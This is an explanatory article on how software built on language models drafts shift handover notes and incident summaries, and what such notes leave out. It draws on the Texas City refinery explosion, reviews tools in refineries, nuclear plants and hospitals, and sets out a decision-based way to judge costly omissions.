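# Machine-written shift handover notes and incident summaries, and what they leave out

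## What does a shift handover have to tell the next operator?

In a shift handover, one person or crew passes a running operation to the next. Refineries, power grids, data centres and hospital wards run day and night, so their staff work in shifts, often of eight or twelve hours. The outgoing and incoming operators usually talk, and the outgoing operator also writes a handover note, an account of the shift for the incoming one. An incident summary is a similar text about a single abnormal event, such as a leak or an outage, for people who did not follow it. Software built on language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now drafts many of these texts from machine and staff records. The drafts are far shorter than the records, and someone who reads only the draft cannot tell what it leaves out.

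Much of the information for a handover comes from the control room, where a few people supervise equipment they may not be able to see. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), its report on an accident at BP's refinery in Texas City, describes a typical control room. A single operator ran three process units from a desk with eight monitors, plus four more for critical alarms, about 150 metres from the unit that exploded.

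Instruments on the equipment send readings to the operator's desk all the time, and an instrument's stored readings are its sensor history. An alarm is a sound or flashing display that goes off when a reading crosses a set limit. An event log lists alarms, valve movements and operators' commands in time order. These, together with work orders (requests for repairs) and whatever the staff write down, form the source record from which a person or program writes the handover note.

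### State, meaning and likely course

An incoming operator needs a working picture of the plant, not the whole source record, which they could not read in full and would gain little from trying to. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this picture situation awareness. The usual definition comes from Mica Endsley, a researcher in the field. *Situational Awareness*, a short guide from the engineers' association IEEE, explains that situation awareness has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting where they are heading.

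For example, a tank's level gauge might read 99 percent. Noticing that number is the first level of situation awareness. The second is understanding that the gauge has reached the top of its range and can no longer show how much liquid stands above it. The third is predicting that, if somebody restarts the inflow while the outlet is shut, the tank will keep filling and the gauge will give no warning. A note that gives only the number leaves the next operator to work out the rest just after arriving, with many other things to look at. Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, names attention and working memory as critical limits on what operators can take in.

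*Safe Communication at Shift Handover* (Adamson, Lardner and Miller, 1995) found that the log books people kept at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland mostly recorded past events. They contained little about what should or might happen next and no specific reference to safety.

A bare note is sometimes enough because two operators who have both been on duty for several days have much the same mental model of the plant. One can write in shorthand and the other will fill the gaps correctly. When one operator is inexperienced or returning from a long absence, or when conditions are abnormal, their models differ. The operators then have to ask and answer questions to bring their models into line, which they can't do through a written note.

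### Preparation, handover and cross-checking

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides a shift changeover into three parts. The outgoing staff prepare, both sides meet to exchange the information the task requires, and the incoming staff check that information as they take over responsibility. HSE wants the meeting to be face to face, to use both speech and writing, and to last as long as needed, with both sides responsible for its success. It also wants employers to work out beforehand what information the incoming staff need. Because most of the accidents it traces to poor handover involved planned maintenance, it wants employers to finish maintenance jobs within one shift where they can.

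The best-known case is Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform that exploded in 1988. A crew had removed a safety valve from a pump and put a blank metal plate in its place, and the next shift did not know. When another pump gave trouble, they restarted the one without its valve. According to the public inquiry, as cited in Human Factors 101's *Communications*, a guide on a specialist website, the platform had no written handover procedure, and the lead operator decided for himself what to write on his notepad and pass on.

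Some changeovers carry more risk than others. Wilkinson and Lardner (2013), in *Shift Handover After Buncefield*, a review prompted by the 2005 explosion at an English fuel depot, list the ones to watch:

- those after a long absence
- those between experienced and inexperienced staff
- those during a plant upset
- those that fall in the middle of a maintenance job
- those at which a safety system is overridden or out of service

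A handover on a twelve-hour shift may take up to half an hour, they write, though a simple process needs less. Twelve-hour shifts mean fewer handovers, and the same two people often relieve each other. That helps continuity, but if one of them passes on a mistaken account in the morning, the other may repeat it back in the evening, with nobody new to question it.

There is little research behind this advice. Wilkinson and Lardner trace most of it to Lardner's unpublished 1992 thesis and find little original work since. They argue that the problem is companies' inconsistent use of good guidance they have had for years, and that cross-checking by the new shift gets too little attention.

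*Effective Shift Handover*, from the control-system maker Honeywell, cites a finding from aviation maintenance that crews who met face to face with written support made fewer errors than crews who relied on writing and had a supervisor relay anything spoken. A better note would therefore not obviously replace the conversation. Going through the logs still matters, though. Safety Solutions' *Handover tools and techniques for high-risk industries* describes a later review in which 12 of 14 papers on energy production put it among the top priorities at handover.

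Most of this evidence comes from oil, gas and chemical sites. A year earlier, Wilkinson and Lardner also looked at nuclear plants, aviation and hospitals in *Pass It On! Revisiting Shift Handover After Buncefield*. The principles hardly changed across these settings, but the content did. Air traffic controllers, for example, follow a fixed list that includes barometric pressure, the runway in use and the weather. Hospital handovers involve more people at once, including several doctors, so a lesson from a refinery applies to a ward only in general terms.

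### Texas City, March 2005

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at the Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. The crew had been restarting a unit after a maintenance outage, and some of the unit's safety instruments were not working. That morning's shift changeover was therefore high-risk by Wilkinson and Lardner's list. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reconstructed it almost minute by minute.

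The accident involved a distillation tower, 170 feet (52 metres) tall, that separated a liquid called raffinate into lighter and heavier parts. A transmitter measured the liquid level at the bottom, but only across a five-foot span within the lowest nine feet. One of the two high-level alarms went off when the transmitter reading reached 72 percent. The other used a switch independent of the transmitter and should have sounded at 7.9 feet, or about 78 percent.

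During the night, the outgoing shift's lead operator filled the tower until the transmitter read 99 percent. The first alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m., but the second never sounded. The startup procedure called for 50 percent, but operators regularly went higher because they feared that a sudden drop in level would damage the furnace downstream. In 15 of 19 startups over five years, including this one, the liquid rose above the transmitter's range. Investigators later calculated that the level that night was 13 feet, four feet above the highest point the transmitter could measure. The lead operator then stopped the startup halfway, with the outlet valve shut, and left the rest to the day shift. He had not marked off the completed steps in the procedure, and the procedure had no instructions for stopping a startup halfway and resuming it later.

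The operator had worked from a small satellite control room near the unit, and he went home shortly before 5 a.m., about an hour early. The logbook in the central control room had one line on the whole operation: "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." ISOM was the isomerisation unit, raff was raffinate, and to pack equipment meant to fill it.

The day board operator arrived shortly after six. The night board operator handed over to him face to face, but had been running other units and could tell him little beyond what was in the logbook. The day supervisor who knew the unit came more than an hour late and spoke to nobody from the night shift.

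From the one line, the day operator inferred that the night shift had put liquid only in the tower, but the heat exchangers, piping and other equipment were full too. His mistake probably mattered because, in his experience, the tower level fell when the pumps started, as liquid left the tower to fill the equipment around it. Anyone who believed that equipment was empty would expect the level to fall, and would see a high starting level as a sensible reserve.

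His screen showed part of what the line left out. He saw a reading of 97 percent when circulation began and thought it normal. He remembered seeing that the night shift had acknowledged the first alarm. He could not see how far the liquid was above the transmitter's range, or which steps of the procedure his colleagues had completed.

The operator also could not know that the second alarm had failed, but this time the logbook left it out because the night shift had not noticed either. Neither the procedure nor the training material gave the alarm's set point, and an alarm that fails to sound leaves no entry in an event log. To find the fault, someone would have had to know the set point, compare it with the 99 percent reading and ask why only one alarm was sounding. Later that day the operator took the second alarm's silence as confirmation that the level was falling.

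The liquid level was rising because feed flowed in from 9:51 a.m. with the outlet closed, but the wrongly calibrated transmitter showed a slow decline.

| Time | Transmitter reading | Height the reading implied | Actual height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

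At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled over the top of the tower and the relief valves opened. They discharged into an old vent stack that had no flare to burn off the vapour. Fuel shot from the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which ignited six minutes later.

The Safety Board names poor communication at shift turnover as one of many factors in the explosion. The level gauge was faulty, and the sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, was too dirty to read. The control system showed inflow and outflow on separate screens. The experienced supervisor left at 10:47 for a family emergency, and nobody with his knowledge of the unit replaced him. Operators had worked twelve-hour shifts for at least 29 days straight. Years of budget cuts contributed to these problems. The people who died were in or around office trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the vent stack. The U.S. Chemical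 Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, a digest from March 2025, again stresses fatigue and management decisions.

Communication also failed within the day shift. People at a morning meeting concluded that the startup should not go ahead, because they believed the storage tanks were full, but no one told the crew. Then, after a hurried exchange by phone and radio, the board operator thought he had to keep the outlet to the heavy raffinate tank shut, while his colleague believed they had been talking about the light raffinate.

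BP's *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* (2005), an interim account by the company's own team, gave more weight to the staff's actions. It argued that the crew would have prevented the explosion by following the startup procedure, even though it was outdated. The Safety Board answered that the crew did what crews had done in most earlier startups, and that managers had let the procedure diverge from practice.

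Neither account shows that a fuller logbook entry would have prevented the disaster. A line such as "tower at 99 percent" might have changed nothing, since the day operator saw nearly the same figure and was content with it. A note explaining the figure would have been more useful. It could have said that the liquid was above the range of the gauge, that its true height was unknown, and that the second alarm should have sounded but did not. No single entry in the source record contained that explanation, so somebody had to work it out.

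### What human notes are like

Software should not be measured against an ideal human note-taker, because people also sign false records. The day before the explosion at Texas City, instrument technicians had begun testing the critical alarms when a supervisor told them there was no time for more. Most of the alarms went untested, but the supervisor initialled the startup procedure to show that the checks were complete. A supervisor who had heard that a pressure control valve was not working signed that all control valves had passed their tests. A trainee, on his supervisor's orders, initialled the steps on adequate staffing and on correcting unsafe conditions. The next reader would have found this paperwork more detailed than the logbook but less accurate.

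Adamson and colleagues watched fifteen handovers on ordinary days at Grangemouth, each lasting between one and eleven minutes. None included every safe behaviour on the researchers' list. In a fifth of them the outgoing operator showed no sign of having prepared, and only one person took notes. However, every incoming operator read back through earlier logs afterwards, and the observers found no evidence of an actual misunderstanding. The operators had volunteered and knew someone was watching, so unobserved handovers may well have been worse. Structured logbooks, with set headings, later improved what people wrote down.

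### A lossy channel

A handover note is what engineers call lossy, because it leaves out information that nobody can rebuild from what remains. A zip file, by contrast, is smaller than the original document but lets a computer restore every character. One sensor that takes a reading every second produces 43,200 numbers in a twelve-hour shift, and a large plant has many sensors, so a page of text cannot hold all their readings.

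The Texas City logbook line could describe a tower filled to 50 percent, as the procedure required, or one filled to 13 feet. The heat exchangers could have been full or empty, and the second alarm working or broken. A careful reader could not have told from the line which conditions were real. Investigators determined them from the control system's stored data, instrument tests, calculations and interviews. The Safety Board's report also quotes the line inconsistently, giving it elsewhere as "ISOM: Packed raff with raff."

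A handover note has to leave some things out if anyone is to be able to read it at six in the morning. Wilkinson and Lardner advise keeping unnecessary information out of handovers, because staff come to value padded handovers less. With a complete copy of the event log, the incoming operator would have to select what matters while knowing less about the night than the person who worked it.

A second loss occurs when the note is read. Adamson and colleagues criticise what they call the conduit metaphor, the habit of talking as if words were a pipe that carries meaning from one head to another. Readers construct a meaning from the words and from what they already expect. The logbook entry mentioned the "unit", and the day operator took that to mean the tower. Asking the man who had filled it would have cleared up the misunderstanding, but he had left the refinery an hour before the day operator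 arrived.

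## How does software write a handover note, and where is this done?

Before a language model writes a handover note, other software chooses which part of the source record the model will receive. In *LLM4Log*, Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) reviewed 145 papers on language models that analyse software logs. They found that log-summarising systems typically group the raw lines, select the ones that seem important, and then have the model write the summary.

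The review covers logs from computer systems such as cloud services, where engineers use summaries to hand over on-call duty, the job of responding when something breaks. It leaves out sensor readings, which make up much of a plant's source record, so the methods it covers apply better to a refinery's alarm lists and event logs than to its sensor histories. The steps are much the same in either setting. Each step can lose information, and only some of these losses leave a trace that a person could find later.

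### Choosing what the model receives

The program needs a time window, usually the shift for a handover note. Ma and colleagues describe systems that split logs by time, by number of lines, or by an identifier shared by all the lines about one job. A note that starts at 6 p.m. leaves out that somebody switched off a safety device at 4 p.m. If the note gives its start and end times, the reader at least knows that it does not cover the afternoon. When the shift changes at 6 a.m., an alarm that lasts from 5:50 to 6:10 falls into two notes, and perhaps neither gives its full length.

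Next, the program collects records from the systems it is connected to. Wolters Kluwer (2021) lists the usual sources for a digital shift log: work permits, sensor histories, alarms, the control system and incident reports. XMPro, which sells handover software, says relevant information is also scattered across "informal channels". A phone call between two operators won't appear in any connected system unless one of them writes it down.

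Records written by people also have gaps. *Process safety and operational integrity rely on effective shift handovers*, an oil industry article in JPT, reports that reviews found 80 percent of facility logbooks were unstructured and lacked key information.

Some events never become records, like the failure of the second alarm at Texas City. Engineers can also unintentionally build this kind of gap into a system. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes an event log made for a language model to read. A digital twin, a software copy of the equipment, adds a line of plain English when something changes, such as a conveyor starting or a workpiece passing a certain point. Engineers write these short descriptions in advance, so if nobody has written one for an overheating conveyor motor, the log will have no line about it.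 Someone reading the log could not see that the line was missing, and would have to check the motor or a separate temperature record to find out.

The program then filters and groups what it has collected, because one worn sensor can set off the same alarm hundreds of times in a night. A common method is to sort messages into templates. "Pump 4 pressure 6.1 bar" and "Pump 4 pressure 7.9 bar" share a template, so the program can count them as two messages of one type. If it keeps only the count, it loses the fact that the pressure rose. Ma and colleagues point out that simple counts also preserve little about the order of events. The lines that matter most for a diagnosis, they write, are often rare or buried among routine ones, so a filter that favours frequent messages may drop them.

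Other filters judge which alarms are important. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) concerns software that monitors machines for signs of wear. It suggests that an AI agent, a language-model program that carries out tasks in several steps, could spare operators many irrelevant alarms by ranking alarms by urgency or discarding redundant ones about faults already detected, such as a bad cable. However, if the machine with the bad cable develops a real fault, the agent may mistake the new alarms for redundant ones and discard them too. They would still be in the alarm list, but someone reading the note would have no reason to check there unless it included a line such as "214 alarms from sensor 12 left out".

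Many systems also retrieve related entries from outside the window, such as those about the last time a pump failed. A program converts each entry into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that entries with similar meanings get similar numbers even if their wording differs. It converts the search query the same way and fetches the entries whose embeddings are closest to the query's.

*eLog Analysis for Accelerators* (Sulc, Hellert and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that summarizes logbook entries at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which runs a particle accelerator. The program runs an embedding search and an ordinary keyword search. The two searches score entries on different scales, so the program combines each entry's rank in the two lists instead. A slower, more accurate model then rescores the best candidates, and the program discards those below a cut-off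 that the developers set by experiment. Only the remaining entries reach the language model that writes the summary. An entry just below the cut-off stays in the logbook, but someone who reads only the summary cannot tell that it narrowly missed.

A language model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, and long inputs cost more and add noise. Ma and colleagues conclude that how the logs are prepared often limits the quality of a summary more than how well the model writes. That is plausible, but their section on summarisation relies mainly on one benchmark, LogEval, and one assistant, logSage. They treat another system, LogLM, only as related work because it explains single messages rather than summarising many. LogEval scores summaries partly by how many words they share with a reference text, and Ma and colleagues warn that such scores only partly reflect how useful a summary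 is during an incident.

### Drafting, fitting and signing

The language model can now draft the note. In an extractive summary, the system copies selected lines from the record. The summary may omit a lot, but a reader can find every line of it in the log. In an abstractive summary, the model writes a new account, which is easier to read but can go wrong in more ways. "Level 99 percent, top of gauge range" may become "level high", which omits the warning that the gauge can't measure any higher. The model may also merge two events into one, or add a fabrication, a statement that the source record does not support. Sulc and colleagues report fabricated content in summaries at Berkeley, especially from smaller models. logSage's developers try to reduce the problem by having the model rewrite evidence that earlier steps have selected and grouped, instead of raw logs.

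Losses at this step are easier to find than earlier ones because, if the system stores the text that the model received, someone can compare it with the draft. The comparison cannot reveal an alarm that a filter removed or an event that no sensor recorded, because neither text contains it. If a study checks notes only against the model's input, its published error rate will therefore exclude everything lost before that point.

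Most products then fit the draft into a template. XMPro's briefings have sections on safety status, production, equipment condition, operational issues and actions for the incoming team. Fixed headings make some gaps easy to notice, such as an empty safety section. But "nothing to report" could mean a quiet night or a broken connection to the safety log. An operator's feeling that a pump sounds odd doesn't fit well under any of these headings, so the note may omit it.

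Finally, a person may edit the draft or sign it off. A good editor can add details that no system recorded but the outgoing operator may remember. Editors can also delete details, which leaves a trace only if the software keeps the earlier version. At the end of a twelve-hour shift, a supervisor may well approve a draft without checking it against any other source.

### Staff notes, machine data or questions

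Handover programs differ most in the material they start from. Some use only what staff have written. Oracle's *Generate Shift Summary for the Production Supervisor* describes a feature of the company's factory software that merges the handover notes from all the workstations in a supervisor's area and includes "exceptions", which are problems that staff have formally reported. The supervisor gets a summary with highlights and points that may need attention, and can add comments before saving it. The feature is off by default. Oracle strongly encourages factories to have operators enter notes as things happen, because the quality of the summary depends on those notes.

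Staff notes are a useful starting point because the operators have already judged what matters. But the program is condensing text that was already short, and it cannot supply what nobody wrote down. At Texas City, its only input from the night shift would have been the single logbook line about raffinate.

XMPro's software draws on production data, maintenance records, safety logs and sensor histories. Innovapptive's *Shift Handover Software* advertises a shift log that "builds itself from field data". The product also flags problems carried over from earlier shifts and files open ones as jobs in the company's maintenance system.

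Such a program at Texas City could have put the 99 percent reading and the 3:09 a.m. alarm into the note. It would have found no entry for the second alarm and no explanation of why the lead operator stopped halfway. Machine data include many facts that staff leave out, but little about what those facts mean or what anyone intended.

Other systems answer questions about the logbook instead of writing a note. The best-documented examples are at particle accelerators, where staff, like those at industrial plants, write short, jargon-filled entries about equipment they run from a control room. But a missed entry at an accelerator is more likely to lead to lost research time than to deaths, so a tool's success there is weak evidence that it is safe enough for a refinery.

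Fermilab, near Chicago, has kept an electronic logbook since 2013. According to Sulc and colleagues, its main control room now has a tool called Smart Search, which finds entries similar in meaning to a typed query or to another entry. The search mixed up subsystems that have the same name on different machines, such as "Water". The developers solved this by adding to each entry a sentence that names the machine and subsystem, based on labels the staff had chosen when writing the entry.

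The age of entries was another difficulty, because a six-year-old entry about tuning a machine may match a query closely and still be useless now. The program therefore fetches many entries, uses a natural break in the scores to drop the weak matches, and sorts the rest by date. It shows operators the original wording, so it cannot distort an entry, though it may fail to find one.

SLAC, an accelerator laboratory in California, is building a system that retrieves entries and uses a language model to write an answer from them. Physicists there often post screenshots without explanation, and operators write brief entries, so people struggle to work out afterwards what happened during a shift. In 2025 the developers still planned to add citations to the answers and to link entries to their later amendments. Until they do, an answer could be based on an entry that someone has since corrected.

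In 2025, SLAC was also planning to automate its shift reports. Software would expand each terse entry into a longer "micro-summary" and then combine these into a report. At Jefferson Lab in Virginia, graduate students and specialists record different details of the same event and often omit critical ones, so the laboratory hopes to have language models add technical context to their entries. This might fill gaps, but it would also add text to the logbook that no operator wrote, and later readers would need a way to identify it.

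A system that answers questions is useful to an operator who already suspects a problem. The day operator at Texas City did not suspect one, so such a system would not have helped him. A handover note should therefore include things its reader would not think to ask about.

### Where the tools stand in 2026

Factories and chemical plants have the widest choice of products. Oracle's and XMPro's products both write drafts for a human author, and XMPro's holds each briefing until a supervisor approves it. Innovapptive's advertising suggests that its log needs less human writing, but it is unclear who, if anyone, signs it off. *Putting AI to work for people in chemical processing*, a vendor's article in Processing Magazine, lists draft shift summaries among the uses of generative AI, but adds that plants must first replace paper notes, inspection logs and maintenance reports with searchable data.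 These are all descriptions of what companies sell. There seems to be no independent evaluation of the products, so it is unknown how much their notes leave out.

Some newer industrial systems act on the plant. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reports a live trial at a petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Honeywell's agents make recommendations and some automated decisions on the operator's behalf to deal with abnormal conditions. The trial was a proof of concept, and the announcement describes benefits that Honeywell expects.

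Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, a company announcement from September 2026, describes four agents that look for unusual patterns across thousands of instruments and help staff fix the cause. There is no evidence that either system writes handover notes. XMPro's briefing agent does, and it can include information from other agents in its team. Such a note would partly be software's account of other software, which makes it harder to trust as a record of the shift.

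Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026) covers a set of agents for conventional power stations and waterworks. The company says they help operators resolve problems faster, but it is unclear whether they write handover notes.

Nuclear plants have adopted AI quickly, but mostly to search documents. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes IEEE Spectrum magazine, which reported that nearly all 94 American reactors had been offered AI that year and that most had accepted. A prominent example is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), from the Californian company Atomic Canyon. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes its two parts, one that answers questions about regulations and technical guidance and one that finds reports of past events at plants.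 Atomic Canyon was also developing a troubleshooting assistant, which it aimed to pilot by the end of 2026.

None of these is a tool for writing handover notes. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2025), an industry body that helped develop the assistant, listed the same three uses in a presentation the year before: sharing knowledge, searching past experience and troubleshooting. Nuclear Engineering International reports that NIVA's answers carry citations for staff to check. According to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), Atomic Canyon's founder, Trey Lauderdale, sees AI as a way to help workers do more, never to replace them. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), adds that Lauderdale expects people to keep making operating decisions for a very long time. It describes a rival product, Nuclearn, as another search tool, which helps plants find how they solved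 earlier problems and file documents with the government faster.

A few nuclear projects come closer to writing handover notes. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) described a pilot in which a vendor's chatbot drafted reports from completed work orders, procedures and earlier evaluations to help staff write them faster. There is no sign that these reports included shift notes.

*AI at work* (Burkett, 2025), an article by an employee of the power company Southern Nuclear, describes agents that search past experience, give safety advice and help to write improvement plans. A maintenance supervisor there says that AI tools help to compile regular, concise updates for maintenance teams. *Informing Plant Asset Reliability and Availability Through AI-Driven Analysis of Operator Logs* (Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues, 2026) describes using AI to extract events, such as equipment shutdowns, from logs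 that operators had already written. Such software adds nothing to the next shift's note, but it gives the log a second use, so an event that operators leave out may also be missing from the plant's reliability figures.

The evidence for grid control rooms comes from research on advising operators. In *eGridGPT*, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) present what they call the first effort to use language models for decisions in a grid control room. Their system would read procedures, suggest actions and test them in a simulation. A human operator would make the final decision, because the software has no legal accountability and cannot carry out its own suggestions. The one case study was limited to matching equipment names in two computer models of the same grid. The project does not show that any grid operator uses a language model to write handover notes.

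Writing summaries for the next engineer is an established research goal in cloud operations. In their review, Ma and colleagues list on-call handover and incident reports among the main uses of log summaries, and the tools they describe draft text for engineers to read and act on. However, about two-thirds of the work they reviewed deals with detecting anomalies and sorting messages into templates. Most studies use benchmarks, often the same few public sets of logs, which lack the mixed sources and long chains of cause and effect found in real outages. Even a test on a company's own logs does not show that its engineers rely on the tool during their shifts. The review therefore shows how to build a log summariser but gives little indication of how many companies run one.

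Hospitals have done the most to test machine-written handovers with the people who use them. In *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test*, Hagland (2026) reports that nurses reviewed 117 AI-written summaries after children's operations. They found that the software could make surgeons' notes clearer, but questions remained about accuracy and timeliness. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) cites a study of a language model for nursing handover documents at several hospitals in Taiwan.

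A system at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina comes closest to replacing the doctor as author of the handover note. DIHI, the university's health innovation institute, built it for the 15 senior doctors who take turns running an intensive care unit for heart and lung patients. They used to write their own summaries or hand over by word of mouth. Now, at the end of a shift, the software collects selected notes from each patient's record, writes a summary under headings that doctors designed, and sends it to the incoming doctor by email or chat. Doctors still write the notes that it summarises, but DIHI describes no step at which the outgoing doctor approves the summary.

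The summaries scored highly in DIHI's own checks, including 98.4 percent for factual accuracy. The 8,924 outputs behind these scores came from only about 97 cases, which the developers ran four times and judged on 23 measures. Doctors disliked the chat channel, and DIHI was still looking for a better way to deliver the summaries before using the system at full scale. DIHI argues that doctors will write fuller daily notes once they know the software relies on those notes, and it plans surveys before and after deployment to measure how complete the handovers are.

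## Which omissions matter?

A survey of how complete handovers are, like the one DIHI plans, needs a way to tell harmful omissions from harmless ones, because most of a source record should stay out of the note. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for scoring what AI summaries of doctor-patient conversations leave out. In one of its examples, a patient loves iceberg lettuce. A doctor can normally do without this fact, but it may be critical if the doctor suspects an infection with Listeria, a bacterium people can catch from contaminated food. Whether the omission matters depends on the decision the doctor has to make.

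### The cost of an omission

To put a number on an omission, compare the action the reader takes without the missing fact with the action they would take if they had it. The cost of the omission is the expected loss of the action taken without the fact minus that of the action taken with it. An expected loss is an average that weights each possible outcome by its probability. In symbols:

cost = E[L(a₀) | f] − E[L(a₁) | f]

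Here f is the missing fact, a₀ is the reader's action without it, a₁ is their action with it, and L is the loss. Both terms use the probabilities that someone who knows f would assign, because f is true whether or not the reader knows it.

Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, one running and due for maintenance, the other on standby. During the night somebody tested the standby pump and it failed to start, but the note omits this. Postponing the maintenance would mean a loss of 2 units, and losing cooling would mean a loss of 200. The incoming operator knows that standby pumps usually work and puts the chance of failure at 0.5 percent. Going ahead with the maintenance has an expected loss of 0.005 × 200 = 1 unit, which is less than 2, so the operator shuts down the running pump.

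With the test result, the operator would put the chance of failure at 60 percent. Going ahead would have an expected loss of 120 units, so the operator would postpone and lose 2. Omitting the result therefore increases the expected loss by 118 units. If the source record contains 50 facts and the note omits only this one, it scores 98 percent for coverage. A note containing only the failed test would score 2 percent but lead to the right decision.

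The operator should go ahead whenever the chance of failure is below 1 percent, because the expected loss is then less than 2. If the missing fact were a noisy bearing that raised the chance from 0.5 to 0.9 percent, the operator would go ahead with or without it, so the omission would not matter for this decision.

The loss is 118 units only on the rare nights when the test has failed. The operator's two estimates are consistent if one test in 120 fails and a pump that passes always starts. Software that never reported start tests would then cause an average loss of about 1 unit per maintenance decision (118 ÷ 120). All of that loss comes from the few nights when the test has failed, and a trial of a hundred ordinary handovers could easily include none of them.

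The harm from one omission depends on what else is missing, so the harms from separate omissions can't just be added together. If a tag on the standby pump's switch also warns that the pump failed, leaving the test out of the note may do no harm, but losing both warnings causes the full loss of 118. Schumacher and colleagues allow for this by grouping facts that point to the same underlying problem, so that each fact in a group of four gets a quarter of the weight of a fact that stands alone.

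How much an omission matters also depends on how well the reader reasons. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, measure the value of an AI agent's stored records by the loss they help it avoid. In their worked example, a joint release depends on whether one project is complete and whether another has a valid audit receipt. A record that keeps the first project's status but omits the receipt contains half the facts. It has a third of the full record's value to an ideal reader, and none to a reader who falls back on a default plan whenever anything is missing.

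*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this definition on company reports. Two AI models judged whether each report was good, neutral or bad news for investors. Their judgement changed for 31.5 percent of quarterly filings when they read a short AI-written summary instead of the full text, compared with 7.0 percent when they read the full text again.

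Lee and colleagues then added missing facts back to the summaries that had changed a judgement. Restoring caveats, comparisons and similar context brought back the judgement formed from the full text in 37 percent of cases. Adding the same number of random or boilerplate facts did so in 16 to 19 percent. The readers were AI models, and their original judgement was not necessarily correct. But the same method could work for handover notes, by adding a missing fact back and checking whether the operator decides differently.

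### How short can a note be?

Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, describes the shortest a message can be for each level of loss the receiver will tolerate. *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (2025) explains this limit and measures a summary's loss as the percentage of questions the summary leaves unanswered. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization* (2025) shows that such a limit applies to summarisers in general, once someone has chosen how to measure loss.

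How much the note must include depends on the definition of loss. If loss is the share of facts dropped and the plant tolerates 2 percent, the note must keep 49 of its 50 facts. If loss is instead the expected cost of the maintenance decision, one sentence about the standby pump is enough.

*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, measures the loss from compressing a history as the difference in value between the best action given the full history and the action the agent takes from the compressed version. Two histories can share a compressed version exactly when one action is close enough to the best in both. So a handover note can use the same line for two nights when the standby pump passed its test at different pressures, but it needs a different line for a night when the pump failed, even if the logs look similar.

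Similar wording is therefore a poor guide to what a note can merge or drop. In the study, on a benchmark of long conversations, a memory organised by decisions recovered 83 percent of the evidence needed to answer questions, compared with 66 percent for a memory organised by description with the same budget. This is a reason to be cautious about logbook tools that choose entries by their similarity to a query.

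A related result, the data-processing inequality, implies that rewriting a note cannot restore information the note has lost. A language model given only the note can make it clearer or longer, but anything it adds about the night is a guess. To recover the failed pump test, the model has to go back to the source record.

*On Experiments* (2025) gives a short proof of the version that applies to decisions. Anyone who has the original can produce the processed version and act on it, so the original must be at least as useful for any decision. The proof assumes that reading and thinking take no effort, but a tired operator with ten minutes to spare may well decide better with a good note than with the whole log.

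In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026), AI agents took turns playing small games with hidden rules, and each left a 300-character note for the next. These chains of agents learned less than a single agent that kept its whole history. When each agent could read the record of every earlier turn before writing its note, instead of only the previous note and its own turn, the chains made up 70 to 82 percent of the shortfall in the games where it was largest, even though the notes did not get longer. The games are far simpler than running a plant, but the result suggests that software should write each handover note from the source record rather than from the previous note.

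### Kinds of omission that tend to be costly

Accident investigations, handover guidance and experiments with AI agents suggest eight kinds of fact that a note should rarely leave out. Nobody has measured how much harm omitting each kind causes on average. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of fact | Example | What the reader may do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled protection | Technicians have bypassed the switch that stops a compressor at high pressure | Raise the pressure and count on the switch |
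| Unfinished work | A fitter has loosened a pipe joint and will finish tomorrow | Send liquid through the pipe |
| Test not done | The crew skipped the weekly test of the fire pump | Start risky work and rely on the fire pump |
| Alarm that should have sounded | A tank level passed the alarm limit and no alarm followed | Take the continuing quiet as good news |
| Conflicting readings | Two thermometers on one reactor differ by 30 degrees | Trust whichever reading is on the screen |
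| Repeated minor fault | A fan has stopped and restarted on four nights in a row | Restart it again and think no more of it |
| Uncertainty | The crew suspects a leak but has not confirmed it | Treat the leak as certain, or never look for it |
| Reason behind an action | An operator closed a valve to isolate a cracked pipe | Open the valve to restore the flow |

The omissions that matter make an abnormal plant look normal or an unsafe next step look safe. They often concern something the operator relies on without thinking about it, such as a switch that should work in an emergency. A routine production figure may take up more of the log but have no effect on what anyone does.

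Some omissions are easy for software to find. A bypass or an unfinished job should have a permit or work order, so a program can search for open ones. But it can detect a skipped test or a silent alarm like the one at Texas City only by comparing the record with a test schedule or a list of alarm limits.

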